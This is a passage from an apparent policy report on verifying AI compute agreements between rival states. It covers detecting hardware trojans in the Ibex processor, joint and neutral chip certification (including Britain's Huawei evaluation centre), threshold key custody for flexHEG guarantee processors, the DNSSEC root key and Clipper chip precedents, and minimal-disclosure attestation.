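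They studied how much harm such an exchange could do in Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses. Exchanging three cells in a 65-nanometer version, or two in a 28-nanometer version, was enough to make the processor treat every program as having the highest level of access. A program could then read secret keys or bypass secure boot. The researchers altered complete chip layouts but did not manufacture the chips or carry out such attacks. In a guarantee processor, such a change could let the prover forge reports even if the published design were flawless.

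Designers can identify the lookalikes in a cell library once and then avoid using them. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. When Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28-nanometer Ibex without the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs, the chip's area grew by only 0.013 percent, and its speed and power use changed by less than 0.05 percent. Analyzing the 28-nanometer chip took about a day of computing on a laptop and a few hours of an analyst's time, not counting preparation and imaging.

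The 2026 study shows that chip designers can deal with much of the detection problem before manufacture, although the 2023 result had made it look like a problem for microscope makers. Two governments that agreed on an open design could also agree on which cells to leave out, and each could check the layout to confirm that the other had complied.

Avoiding cells that look alike stops only attackers who swap one cell for another. A foundry can also alter the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts, which may leave no obvious trace in an ordinary image. Some electron microscope techniques can reveal such changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that covering a whole chip uniformly would be costly and difficult. Their study excludes these attacks and other changes to the manufacturing process, and they concede that no practical defense exists against an attacker with essentially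 unlimited control of production.

### Whether hardware trust can be measured

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys these problems with cooperation between rival states in mind, aiming to make trust in hardware "measurable rather than assumed". Its threat model covers attacks from design through manufacturing and highlights those with the greatest impact. The paper concludes that no single technique provides enough protection and calls for several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Neutral certifiers and ways of sharing data without exposing trade secrets would make these checks easier to carry out in a secretive industry.

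In a monitored data center, the top tier would presumably contain the chips that hold signing keys or decide what goes into a report. A chip that controls a cooling fan could need only routine tests. This ranking saves a lot of work, as long as the less critical chips cannot interfere with the critical ones.

Different checks can be more effective together than separately, as the Ibex trojan illustrates. Its exchange of two cells was invisible under the microscope, but the trojan was always active, so anyone who ran a program that tried to read forbidden memory would have noticed it. To hide from such tests, the attacker would need a trigger, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to require significantly more exchanged cells. Each additional exchange gives examiners another chance to find the trojan under the microscope. If they have an independent 50 percent chance of noticing each exchange,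 the probability that they miss all of them is 25 percent for two exchanges and about 0.1 percent (0.5^10) for ten. The attacker can avoid these odds by exchanging only cells that look alike under the microscope, unless the designers have already excluded such cells.

The resulting measurement would be harder to interpret, because each detection rate is accurate only for a particular attacker. Puschner's team found 92.5 percent of all the changes but only 50 percent of the cell exchanges at 28 nanometers, and an attacker who chose only identical-looking cells could have brought the rate close to zero. Trust in hardware can be measured, much as a crash test measures a car's safety, but an attacker can study the test and change methods to evade it.

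Cankaya draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulties and proposes that each side rely only on chips it made itself. His system needs no newly designed chips and could in principle use off-the-shelf parts, since much of its security would come from guards and access controls. The two proposals differ largely because they assume different opponents. Dorschel and colleagues consider an intruder or a single foundry employee, who can alter a file but cannot redirect the whole factory, as the government in Cankaya's worst case could. The experiments provide little evidence on whether an examiner could find what a foundry had hidden under state orders.

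Even so, giving up on shared silicon altogether seems premature. A trojan leaves permanent physical evidence in every altered chip, so a state that planted trojans in 2027 could be caught if someone examined a sample with the better microscopes of 2032. That risk should help deter a government that wants to cheat undetected. The deterrent is weaker if the government can blame a packaging firm in another country, so the parties would need records of who had handled each batch. AI data centers contain both simple and complex chips, and the case for giving up is much stronger for the complex ones.

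### A small processor beside a large accelerator

The examiners in Bochum worked on small chips and had the layouts. A rival checking a leading AI chip would face a much larger chip without its layout, which chipmakers such as Nvidia keep secret. At the Bochum examiners' rate of false alarms, a chip with a billion standard cells would leave more than 300,000 cells to check by hand. AI chips are also made with processes several generations newer than 28 nanometers. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become still harder to distinguish as they shrink, though they base this on a single 28-nanometer library. Harack and colleagues still appear to be right that verifying the whole structure of the most advanced chips is infeasible.

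The guarantee processor that Aarne and Petrie propose could avoid most of these difficulties. Its design would be open, so examiners would have a layout to compare with the finished chip. If the designers chose an older process and excluded lookalike cells, examiners could apply the methods from Bochum almost unchanged. The verifier could also spare many samples for destructive testing. Changes that ordinary images don't show would remain a risk, which the two sides could reduce by watching production together.

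An older process also makes the processor slower. Its designers want it to recheck one operation in 192. If it could recheck only one in 19,200, the prover would have to make about 60,000 false declarations, instead of about 600, before the chance of catching at least one reached 96 percent. A large training run involves so many operations that this weaker detection might be tolerable.

A more serious obstacle is that an older chip might be too slow for a device in a network controller, which has to keep up with all the traffic passing through it. Designers could use a fast modern chip to handle the traffic and a small older one to hold the keys and sign the reports. But the older chip would sign whatever the fast chip passed to it, so the verifier would have to trust the fast chip as well. An older process therefore suits a device that holds keys or checks occasional samples much better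 than one that has to read all the traffic.

A trustworthy guarantee processor can also compensate for some of what nobody can verify in the accelerator. If a hidden circuit falsifies a result, rechecking the result can expose the error. Any data the circuit sends out must pass through the interlock, unless they escape by radio or through variations in power use. The guarantee processor can't override a hidden kill switch, but a state that buys accelerators from its rival faces that risk with or without a treaty. A state that makes its own accelerators can trust them not to shut down on a rival's command, so the small guarantee processor is the only part that both sides need to trust.

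## Joint development and third-party certification

Even if a small guarantee processor is the only chip that both states have to trust, they still have to agree on who designs, makes and examines it. They could choose among four arrangements, all of which leave someone able to cheat. They could design one device together, or each could build its own to a common standard. They could ask a third country or an international body to build it. Or one state could build it and a neutral laboratory could certify it.

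### Designing one device together

Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body would first adopt a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing security chips. They doubt these chips would satisfy rival states for long. Commercial chipmakers plan for attackers weaker than governments, hurry to release products, and sell to buyers poorly equipped to judge security.

If the two states designed a replacement together, each could ask the other to justify every design choice. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, planted subtle weaknesses in two American cryptographic standards. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, generates random numbers from fixed constants whose origin its designers never properly explained. In a joint project, Chinese engineers could reject such constants until the Americans showed how they had chosen them.

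Whoever runs the factory could still alter the chips, so Aarne and Petrie want an international body to oversee production. The factory's machines would need the body's authorization to make a different design, and a representative of each major bloc would be on site at all times. Someone other than the manufacturer would test each chip at a randomly chosen site. The body would also invite outsiders, including intelligence agencies, to try to subvert the process, and reward those who succeeded.

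Inspectors would then pick about one finished device in a thousand for exhaustive tests, and examine some of these under a microscope. If a saboteur has altered 1,000 devices, the sample has a 63 percent chance of including at least one, but with ten altered devices the chance is only 1 percent. Aarne and Petrie think it would be extremely difficult to get even a few altered chips past all these checks. They seem too confident about theft, since one compromised device may be enough to steal a model. A trojan with a rare trigger would also pass the routine tests. The body would assign devices to buyers at random, so the saboteur couldn't choose where the altered ones went. But if ten of 100,000 devices were altered and the target data center received 5,000 of the total, it would have about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one altered device. This oversight works much better against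 a state that wants to evade a limit on training, because that could take thousands of altered devices.

### Two devices built to one standard

A common standard alone would give Washington little reason to trust a Chinese-made device in a Chinese data center. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting a processor from each bloc inside one enclosure. Each bloc would design and make its own processor, both processors would do the same work, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. One bloc could falsify a report only if the other bloc's processor produced the same false output. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, as long as they didn't expect the blocs to collude.

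Everyone would still have to trust the enclosure, so Aarne and Petrie propose putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They suggest this duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 percent to 10 percent of the AI chip's cost, which they think states could tolerate.

However, either government could shut the device down by making its own processor give a wrong answer, so each would have the kill switch that the other fears. The device could instead report the disagreement and keep working, which is good enough for monitoring but not for enforcement. A third processor could break ties, but its maker could side with one bloc to outvote the other.

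### A neutral maker or a neutral certifier

A neutral manufacturer could cheat more easily than anyone else, because both states would have let its devices into their data centers. It could hide a back door in every device or keep copies of the signing keys. A government that pressured the manufacturer's home country, or recruited a few of the manufacturer's engineers, would gain access to its rival's data centers. The rival might take longer to notice than if the devices had come from an obvious opponent.

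A neutral certifier has less power, because it examines devices that someone else has made. A rival that infiltrated it could still get a rigged device approved or leak the maker's secrets. Either state could guard against false approvals by examining a random sample of certified devices itself. The best reason to use a certifier when both states have good laboratories is probably that a manufacturer might let a neutral body see layouts and production records that it would never show a rival.

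Ilhan and colleagues propose private data sharing alongside neutral certifiers, and existing research suggests how that sharing might work. *BlindMarket* (2026) describes a system that lets a company choose and check a block of chip design before buying it, while the vendor keeps the design private and neither side has to trust a third party. But the system checks the logic of the design, so it can't show whether a factory later altered the chip.

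*Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries* deals with software whose source code the supplier wants to keep secret. The two parties share control of a program that examines the code. The customer decides what it checks, and the supplier controls everything it sends or receives. The program then certifies that the delivered software came from the source code it examined. Rival states would still have to agree on a computer to run the program.

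### Dividing the work between factories

Cheating also becomes easier when several people along the supply chain cooperate. NIST, the American standards agency, rates from 0 to 10 how dangerous different groups of insiders would be if they wanted to plant a trojan. The designer, the manufacturer and the integrator, who combines blocks of the design, together score 10. The score drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. Designers are more dangerous than manufacturers because they know which inputs are rare enough to trigger a trojan unnoticed, while a manufacturer has to add circuitry that inspectors might spot.

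NIST intends the scores only as a ranking, so a group that scores 8 is not necessarily a third more dangerous than one that scores 6. The ranking may also underrate the danger from manufacturers. Dorschel and colleagues gave the Ibex processor a trojan by exchanging two or three cells, without adding any circuitry.

A government that controlled its whole domestic chip industry would score 10. The two states could prevent either one from having that much control over the chip by designing it together, making it in one country and testing it in the other. NIST treats testing as critical to security even though testers can't insert a trojan, because a corrupt tester could let tampered chips through.

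Split manufacturing divides the work further by having one factory make the transistors and another add the layers of wiring that connect them. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, set up a program to develop the technique. It wanted Americans to be able to use the best commercial foundries while keeping their designs secret and making sure the chips matched them. A foundry that sees only unconnected transistors has difficulty working out what the circuit does, and therefore what to copy or where a trojan would do the most harm.

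*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) strengthens this protection by locking the transistor layers with a secret key that takes effect only when the second factory adds the wiring. The scheme assumes that the foundry is trying to discover the design. The paper acknowledges that a foundry that already has the full design and wants to plant a trojan is a different problem. A foundry would already have the design if the two states had published it under a treaty, so publication would remove most of the benefit IARPA intended.

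Rivals could still benefit from splitting the work. If an American factory made the transistors and a Chinese factory added the wiring, Chinese engineers could photograph the transistors to check them while they were still exposed. The Americans, however, would have to take finished chips apart to check the wiring. The party that handles the device last has the advantage, as with warhead detectors.

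### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

The closest real-world test of certification began in November 2010, when the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened an evaluation center in Banbury, England, under an agreement with the British government. British operators were using Huawei's equipment in their networks, and the government wanted to know how risky it was. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes how the arrangement worked.

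Huawei owned the center, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products mattered to national security. At the end of 2018 the center had 38 staff, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 an oversight board supervised their work. The head of the NCSC chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy, and other members came from Huawei, government departments and telecoms operators. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed.

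Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether the center was independent of Huawei's headquarters. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, the auditors found that Huawei was late in filling six of nine hardware requests in 2020 and had let the center director's letter of authority lapse. The board concluded that neither problem had affected the center's independence.

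Huawei approved the examiners' building to hold all of its source code, and the examiners could test its equipment in replicas of the operators' networks. In 2018 they completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators. But the center was hardly neutral, since it answered to the buyer's intelligence agency. Huawei accepted this because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. A state that let its rival inspect a monitoring device would have no such commercial incentive, and would probably demand the same access in return.

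In 2016, the HCSEC Oversight Board advised the government that the center's work had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment. In its report on 2017–18, it could give only "limited assurance" of this, and it repeated that judgment in 2019. Examiners kept finding basic faults, such as weak cryptography and default passwords, and some serious flaws persisted across product versions. Huawei proposed to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering, but the board had not yet seen a detailed plan. The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, but an attacker can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one.

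The center also had trouble showing that the code it reviewed was the code running in British networks. Examiners had to rebuild each product and compare it with Huawei's release. The two did not have to match bit for bit, as long as the examiners could explain any differences. Huawei's build process made this very difficult because the computers that assembled the programs contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the tools could produce different output from the same code.

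Huawei and the center tried the comparison on four products. They achieved a repeatable build for one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with other equipment in use. By early 2019 the NCSC considered the method impractical at any useful scale and preferred that Huawei redesign its build process from scratch. The board added that even a perfect match would not show whether the code was secure.

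During 2020, Huawei supplied eight product builds that met the NCSC's standard, and it promised to do the same for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from that December. The board still found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year. The delay in meeting the standard had come from careless engineering, which suggests that a small device with reproducible builds from the start could avoid it.

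### Why Britain excluded Huawei

By the time Huawei fixed those eight builds, the government had decided to remove its equipment from 5G networks. The examiners' findings alone had not led to that decision. In January 2020, after two reports of limited assurance, the NCSC (2020) still advised that operators could use Huawei equipment outside the most sensitive parts of their networks, up to 35 percent. It considered Huawei a high-risk supplier partly because of its poor engineering, but also because Chinese law could compel the company to harm Britain and because the Chinese state carried out cyberattacks against British interests. Inspecting source code could not have removed the last two concerns.

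In May 2020, the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei by requiring suppliers anywhere in the world to get an American license before using controlled American technology to make Huawei-designed chips. The NCSC expected Huawei to respond in one of two ways. It could fit generic processors into products designed for its own chips, which the NCSC did not trust it to do safely. Or it could develop chips and manufacturing tools without American technology, a "truly Herculean task" that would normally take decades. The center would then have had to examine unfamiliar tools as well as unfamiliar products, and the NCSC thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in the results.

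On July 14, the National Security Council, chaired by the prime minister, decided to exclude the company. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and had to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's announcement, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*. The government said it made the decision because of the sanctions' effect on security. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s 5G equipment*, described the decision as giving in to pressure from the United States and from many members of the ruling Conservative Party. Both accounts could be true, since the sanctions were a form of American pressure.

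The technical failures were Huawei's poor code and the difficulty of matching it to the shipped software. The British government had known about both for years and chosen to manage them. The sanctions were a political act by another country, although the NCSC's forecast of how they would affect Huawei's products was a technical judgment. The decision to remove equipment already in place looks more political, because the NCSC was still willing to oversee existing 5G equipment. Ministers were also more lenient on fiber broadband, giving operators a transition period so that they would not depend on a single supplier. The BBC reported in *Huawei 5G kit must be removed from UK by 2027* that ministers expected the ban on new purchases to delay 5G by a year.

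### Who could be neutral for AI chips

Through the sanctions, the United States also obstructed the evaluation center, a certifier in an allied country, without bribing or infiltrating anyone. The center was on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, because it was part of Huawei's British subsidiary. The NCSC understood the new rule to mean that Huawei could no longer send the center the affected products or their designs, and concluded that Britain's whole strategy for managing the risk would not be viable while this continued. In November 2020, Huawei moved the center into a separate company that was not on the list.

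The United States would have similar power over most candidates for a neutral maker of AI chips. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading chips. The Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing. American technology is so common in chipmaking tools that the NCSC doubted whether any supplier could legally make a Huawei-designed chip under the 2020 rule. A factory in Switzerland or Singapore would probably depend on the same tools, so Beijing could reasonably doubt its independence even if its government were neutral. One of the NCSC's tests for a high-risk supplier is how much influence its home state has over it, and Beijing could apply the same test to American, Dutch and Taiwanese companies.

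The problem is smaller for a guarantee processor made with an older process. Many countries, including China, have factories that can make 28-nanometer chips, so each bloc could produce the processor under the other's supervision. Supplies could still be vulnerable because many of those factories also use American equipment. Huawei offered to set aside enough stock to meet two British operators' needs for five years. A treaty body could similarly store finished devices and spares in both blocs before the agreement took effect.

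A certifier needs examiners and microscopes but no chip factory, so a neutral country could host one more easily than it could host a manufacturer. The certifier would have trouble finding staff. The British center struggled to recruit specialists who could also pass the security checks, and a certifier created by treaty would need people whom both the United States and China accepted. It could pair examiners from the two blocs and require both to sign each result. This would make a false approval harder to arrange, but it would also let either side block a correct one.

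## Who holds the keys and who can change the rules

A monitoring device can match its published design exactly and still be under one side's control. Anyone with a copy of its signing key can forge its reports, and anyone who can approve new firmware can change what it does. Inspecting the chip won't reveal that a key has been copied, because copying leaves no mark on the silicon. The two states therefore have to agree on who keeps the keys as well as who makes the device.

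### Device keys, root keys and update keys

Each device signs its reports with a private key, and anyone who copied that key could forge reports on an ordinary laptop. A copied key could also expose secrets if the device uses it for encryption. In one flexHEG protocol, chips encrypt the data they send each other with temporary session keys, and encrypt those session keys with the receiving device's public key. A spy with the matching private key and a recording of the traffic could decrypt the session keys and then the data, and might be able to read an AI model sent between chips.

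The manufacturer uses a root key to sign a certificate for each genuine device's key. Anyone who holds the root key could also certify devices that don't exist. A prover with the root key could run its real chips unmonitored while a laptop signed reports for an imaginary data center. Petrie and Aarne suggest a partial remedy in which every party that monitors production publishes its own table of genuine devices' public keys, and outsiders compare the tables. An invented device would then be missing from the rival's table, even if it had a valid certificate.

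The update key authorizes new firmware or rules. Anyone holding it could install firmware that stopped the chips, leaked data or ignored violations, and every device would accept that firmware as legitimate. Petrie and Aarne also allow an update to change who must approve later updates, so a single malicious update could permanently shut out everyone else.

Officials from both states can share custody of the root key and the update key because they rarely use those keys. They can't share custody of a device key in the same way, because it has to sign reports continually, without waiting for people in both states to approve each one.

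### Splitting a key into shares

Secret sharing lets several parties hold a key that none of them can use alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. For example, it can split a key among five holders so that any three of them can recover it.

1. A computer called the dealer picks a random curve whose value at zero is the key, such as f(x) = 7 + 2x + x².
2. It gives each holder one point on the curve. The five shares are f(1) = 10, f(2) = 15, f(3) = 22, f(4) = 31 and f(5) = 42.
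3. Any three points determine a curve of this type. The first three holders can therefore work out the key as f(0) = 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7.
4. Two holders can't do this, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through their two points.

To require four holders instead of three, the dealer adds an x³ term. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that keeps only remainders, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

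This method would worry rival states because the dealer has the whole key at the start, the computer that combines the shares has it at the end, and either could keep a copy.

A threshold signature lets the holders sign something without ever assembling the key. In one family of schemes, the signature on a hash h is h^s, where s is the key. The calculation uses a special arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work back from h^s to s. Each holder raises h to the power of its own share and publishes the result. Anyone can then combine three results:

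(h^10)^3 × (h^15)^(−3) × h^22 = h^7

Holders use their shares of the key to produce the same signature that the whole key would have produced. They can also generate the shares jointly, so that no dealer ever knows the key.

Petrie and Aarne propose a simpler arrangement for flexHEG. Each of n signers has its own complete key, and the guarantee processor stores the n matching public keys. When an update arrives, the processor hashes it, checks each signature, ignores duplicates from the same signer and installs the update if at least k valid signatures remain. Separate signatures also show who approved the update, which a combined signature may not. Both arrangements require at least k of the n signers to approve an update.

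### Two rivals and a neutral body

Suppose Washington and Beijing each hold two of five shares in the update key, and a neutral body holds the fifth. If three shares are enough to sign an update, either rival can join the neutral body and overrule the other. The two could then slow down the chips the other side uses, or delete its keys from the list of signers. The neutral body would decide every dispute between the rivals, so both would have a strong reason to pressure, bribe or infiltrate it.

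If four of the five shares are needed, each rival has a veto, because withholding its two shares leaves only three. The neutral body then has much less power, since the rivals can approve an update without it. But its share becomes important if another is stolen or lost. If American spies stole one of Beijing's shares, Washington and the neutral body could reach four without Beijing's consent. If Beijing accidentally destroyed a share, all four remaining shares would be needed, so the neutral body would also have a veto.

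When an update needs k of n shares, a party can block it by holding more than n − k. Aarne and Petrie put the minimum at n − k, which is one too few. With five shares and a threshold of four, a party with one share can't stop the holders of the other four from approving the update.

Major states would probably insist on a veto. Without one, the others could write rules that throttled a type of chip used mainly by one country, or that forced the leading AI developer to share its technology. But if every major state has a veto, new rules can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant of them will accept. Giving more states a veto protects better against abuse but slows agreement and probably weakens the rules.

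### Security fixes that need a rival's signature

A state that can veto new rules can also block repairs. Suppose American engineers discover a flaw that lets a prover falsify its reports. They write a fix, but no device will install it until Beijing signs it. Beijing might refuse because it suspects the fix contains a back door, wants a concession on something else, or already knows about the flaw and is using it.

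Any fix to an open device also reveals the flaw, and these devices remain vulnerable until Beijing signs the fix. Reproducible builds would speed up an honest review, but a state could still refuse to sign.

Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a number within an agreed range. A device can apply that distinction by checking whether the number is in range. But it can't determine whether new code only repairs a flaw or also changes the rules, so a security fix would probably need the same four signatures as a new rule. The parties should therefore agree in advance on extra inspections while a known flaw remains unfixed.

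### When the signers cannot agree

If negotiations break down, the chips can either keep running under the old rules or stop until they receive a new signature. If they keep running, a veto preserves the old rules, which suits a state that benefits from them or has found a way around them. If they stop, shared custody lets each side shut off the other's computing by refusing to sign. Beijing already suspects American chips of containing shut-off functions, so it would be unlikely to accept another one in exchange for a veto.

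The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* proposed firmware that several parties would renew through periodic updates. In the version Aarne and Petrie later worked out, every approver has to sign each update, and the update expires after a set time, such as three months. If the device's internal clock reaches that limit before the owner installs a new update, the device locks down.

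Expiry is meant to make owners install stricter rules, which they might otherwise never do. Without it, a state could also wait until its rival had installed an update, then take advantage of being the only one still able to break the new rules. Expiry works as an off-switch because the owner can't forge the missing approval. By contrast, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that an owner could block a message telling the device to stop.

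An approver could demand concessions in return for its signature. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state secretly frees its own chips from the mechanism and then refuses to sign, shutting down everyone else's. To prevent this, they propose letting a smaller number of approvers extend the life of the current firmware without changing it.

How well this works depends on the number. In the five-share example, the choices are:

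| Shares needed for an extension | Who can stop the chips by refusing | Who can secretly keep old rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only all three parties together | Any one party |
| 2 | Only the two rivals together | Either rival alone |
| 3 | Either rival with the neutral body | Either rival with the neutral body |
| 4 | Either rival alone | Only the two rivals together |
| 5 | Any one party | Only all three parties together |

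Requiring two shares seems the best choice for rivals who fear a shut-off, because each can keep its own chips running. But a state could approve stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its data centers. The devices there could not detect that newer rules existed.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices attest to their firmware version and block rollbacks to older versions. A cheating state could still claim that some chips were lost in transit and run them in a secret data center. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and won't approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research. The scheme would fail if the approver had a copy of its key elsewhere.

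### Limiting what a shut-off can do

A device whose firmware expires could fall back on a permanent set of basic permissions, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. These might allow any computation on a small cluster, or the use of models that the parties had approved as safe. Hospitals and businesses could then keep using an approved model during a deadlock, while work on more advanced models stopped. But nobody could force owners to update the basic permissions, so a loophole in them might stay open for the life of the chip. Aarne and Petrie doubt that early flexHEGs could include this safeguard.

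They also consider accepting the shut-off as a benefit, on the grounds that AI development that could have existential consequences should have the consent of every major stakeholder. This would be most feasible if the veto covered only chips used for research and development, and other chips ran under the basic permissions. A state would still give up much more under this arrangement than if it had agreed only to prove its compliance.

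If the agreement covers only verification, the chips don't need expiring permission to run. Petrie and Aarne note that voluntary updates are enough, because each report shows which version of the checks produced it. A deadlock would leave the verifier with outdated reports, but the chips would keep running.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare how stable the two types of agreement would be. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and give both losing an AI race and suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. A state has no incentive to break the agreement if

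W × (1 − r) × p < 1

where W is the value of winning the race, r is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins. If W is 1.5 and r is 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as p is below about 0.74.

Locking the rules into chips could push p above that limit. A state that freed its own chips from the rules could race ahead while its rival's chips still enforced them. Under a verification agreement, the rival could respond as soon as it detected the breach. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable, although its collapse could set off a faster race. The exact limit means little because it depends on guesses about W and r, and few governments would consider losing to a rival as bad as a catastrophe. The comparison between locked rules and verification is more convincing because it depends mainly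 on how quickly the other side can respond.

### The key to the internet's domain names

Internet engineers already share custody of the root key for the domain name system, which converts names such as example.com into the numerical addresses computers use. Digital signatures let computers detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures leads back to this single key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, holds formal ceremonies to use the key.

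The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) from IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the DNS root, requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the hardware that holds the root's signing key. The officers must come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate PTI or Verisign, which maintains the root's data. According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each officer brings a key that opens a safe-deposit box containing credentials for the key ceremony. The officers also witness the ceremony and report back to the wider internet community.

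Such a system needs a plan for missing custodians. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) covers unavailable officers, unavailable facilities and the loss of the key itself. ICANN says the COVID-19 pandemic temporarily forced officers to attend remotely. An emergency procedure is sensible when everyone wants the ceremony to succeed, but a rival could use it to get around a veto by claiming that the other side's absence was an emergency. A treaty would have to define exactly when the signers could proceed without someone.

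The officers have little reason to refuse to take part, and they don't represent hostile governments. DNSSEC Deployment's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010) records that ICANN ran the key service on behalf of the US Department of Commerce when the system began. A network operator who stops trusting the root key can also turn off signature checking and keep using the internet, while the owner of a flexHEG chip couldn't turn off its checks so easily. The ceremonies are good evidence that independent people can guard a key together, but they haven't tested whether rival states can.

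ICANN's process for replacing the root key would be useful in a treaty. ICANN published a new key in January 2025 and scheduled the full switch for October 11, 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. A new key must stay published for 30 days before software that updates its trusted keys automatically will accept it. A guarantee processor could impose a similar delay on any update that changed the list of signers, so that a state about to lose its veto would have time to respond. Urgent security fixes could skip the delay if the device could confirm that they left the list and the approval code unchanged.

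### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls using an algorithm designed by the NSA. Every chip had its own key, and the government would keep a copy so that investigators with legal authorization could listen to calls. It split each copy between NIST and an office of the Treasury Department, so investigators would need both parts to use the key.

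Splitting the Clipper keys between two American agencies gave some protection against a corrupt official or a break-in at one agency. But both were executive-branch agencies under the same president, so the split offered no added protection to a foreign government worried about American surveillance. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

In the five-share example, Washington could give its two shares to different agencies. This would make them harder to steal, but Beijing should still count them as held by one party. It should also count any shares held by a supposedly neutral body as Washington's if Washington could compel that body's staff or seize its equipment.

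Careful custody of the keys also couldn't stop users from evading surveillance. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that the Clipper chip used only a 16-bit checksum to validate the data investigators needed to find and use the right key. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a computer could generate false data until some passed the check. The user could then make encrypted calls that investigators couldn't decrypt with the stored keys.

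### Copies kept by the manufacturer

Each Clipper key had to exist in one piece when someone programmed it into a chip, so splitting the stored copy afterwards did not protect against anyone who had already copied the whole key. The maker of an AI monitoring device could cheat in the same way by keeping copies of the device keys.

If the manufacturer kept copies of the devices' private keys, it could forge reports without changing any firmware, so shared custody of the update key wouldn't prevent forgery. Publishing tables of genuine devices and their public keys wouldn't help either, because the copied private keys would match them. An American manufacturer could help Washington send Beijing false reports that an American data center was following the rules. It could also forge an incriminating report from a device in China, and Beijing would struggle to prove that its device hadn't signed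 it.

One precaution is to have each device generate its key after it leaves the factory, with both sides watching. The private key never has to leave the device. But the manufacturer could have rigged the device's random-number generator to make the key predictable, or added a hidden circuit to leak it, so both sides would still need to inspect the chip's design and its silicon.

If the device contained a processor from each bloc, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, both processors could sign every report. A manufacturer that had copied its own processor's key could then forge only one signature. To forge the other, the prover would have to extract a key from the rival's processor, so the enclosure would still be needed to protect that processor.

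## Attestation that discloses as little as possible

After two states agree on who holds a monitoring device's keys, they still have to agree on what the device will sign. Under minimal disclosure, the verifier learns only the answer the states agreed to disclose. If the United States wants to know whether a Chinese data center ran only approved models, it should get a yes or a no without learning which models ran, who the customers were or how busy the chips were.

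The agreement has to set the questions as well as the form of the answers. A verifier free to choose its own thresholds could ask whether a model has more than 500 billion parameters, then more than 750 billion, and keep halving the range. Twenty answers would narrow the figure to about a millionth of the original range.

### What ordinary attestation reveals

In remote attestation, the verifier sends the device a random number that it has never used before. The device's root of trust signs this number together with a hash of the device's firmware and settings, and the verifier checks both. Without the random number, a prover could change the firmware and keep sending an old report.

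Confidential computing combines remote attestation with protected memory, so that a customer can run a program on someone else's machine without letting the owner read the data. Nvidia's data-center chips have offered it since the H100. Such a chip can attest that it is genuine, that it runs a particular version of its firmware and that its protected mode is on. The Intel or AMD processor beside it attests to the software that started in its own protected memory. Neither report describes the work that followed, so the same software could train a permitted model or a forbidden one and the reports would look the same, unless the software also hashed and signed each job.

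The verifier has to trust Intel or AMD as well as Nvidia, which certifies the chips' keys and publishes the approved measurements. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this approach as fast but dependent on the vendor and the quality of its implementation. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own governments. Researchers have also published physical attacks that undermine this kind of attestation.

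Ordinary attestation also discloses more than the verifier needs. Anyone who learns the exact firmware version knows which flaws to try. A permanent device key lets the verifier count the prover's chips and track each one across reports. Even a hash can reveal data that are easy to guess. If a prover attests to the hash of a publicly available model, the verifier can hash every public model and look for a match. The prover can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the data before hashing them.

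### Commit first, sample later

Cankaya's system doesn't ask the AI chips to attest to anything. It relies on a method known as commit-then-sample:

1. The verifier receives hashes of the data center's traffic and later picks some of them at random. The prover keeps the traffic itself, with a list of the jobs it belongs to.
2. The prover brings the matching records into a sealed room inside its own data center, along with the model and the settings needed to repeat the job.
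3. Computers in the room check the records against the hashes, repeat the computation and screen the results for forbidden uses.
4. Only a verdict leaves the room.

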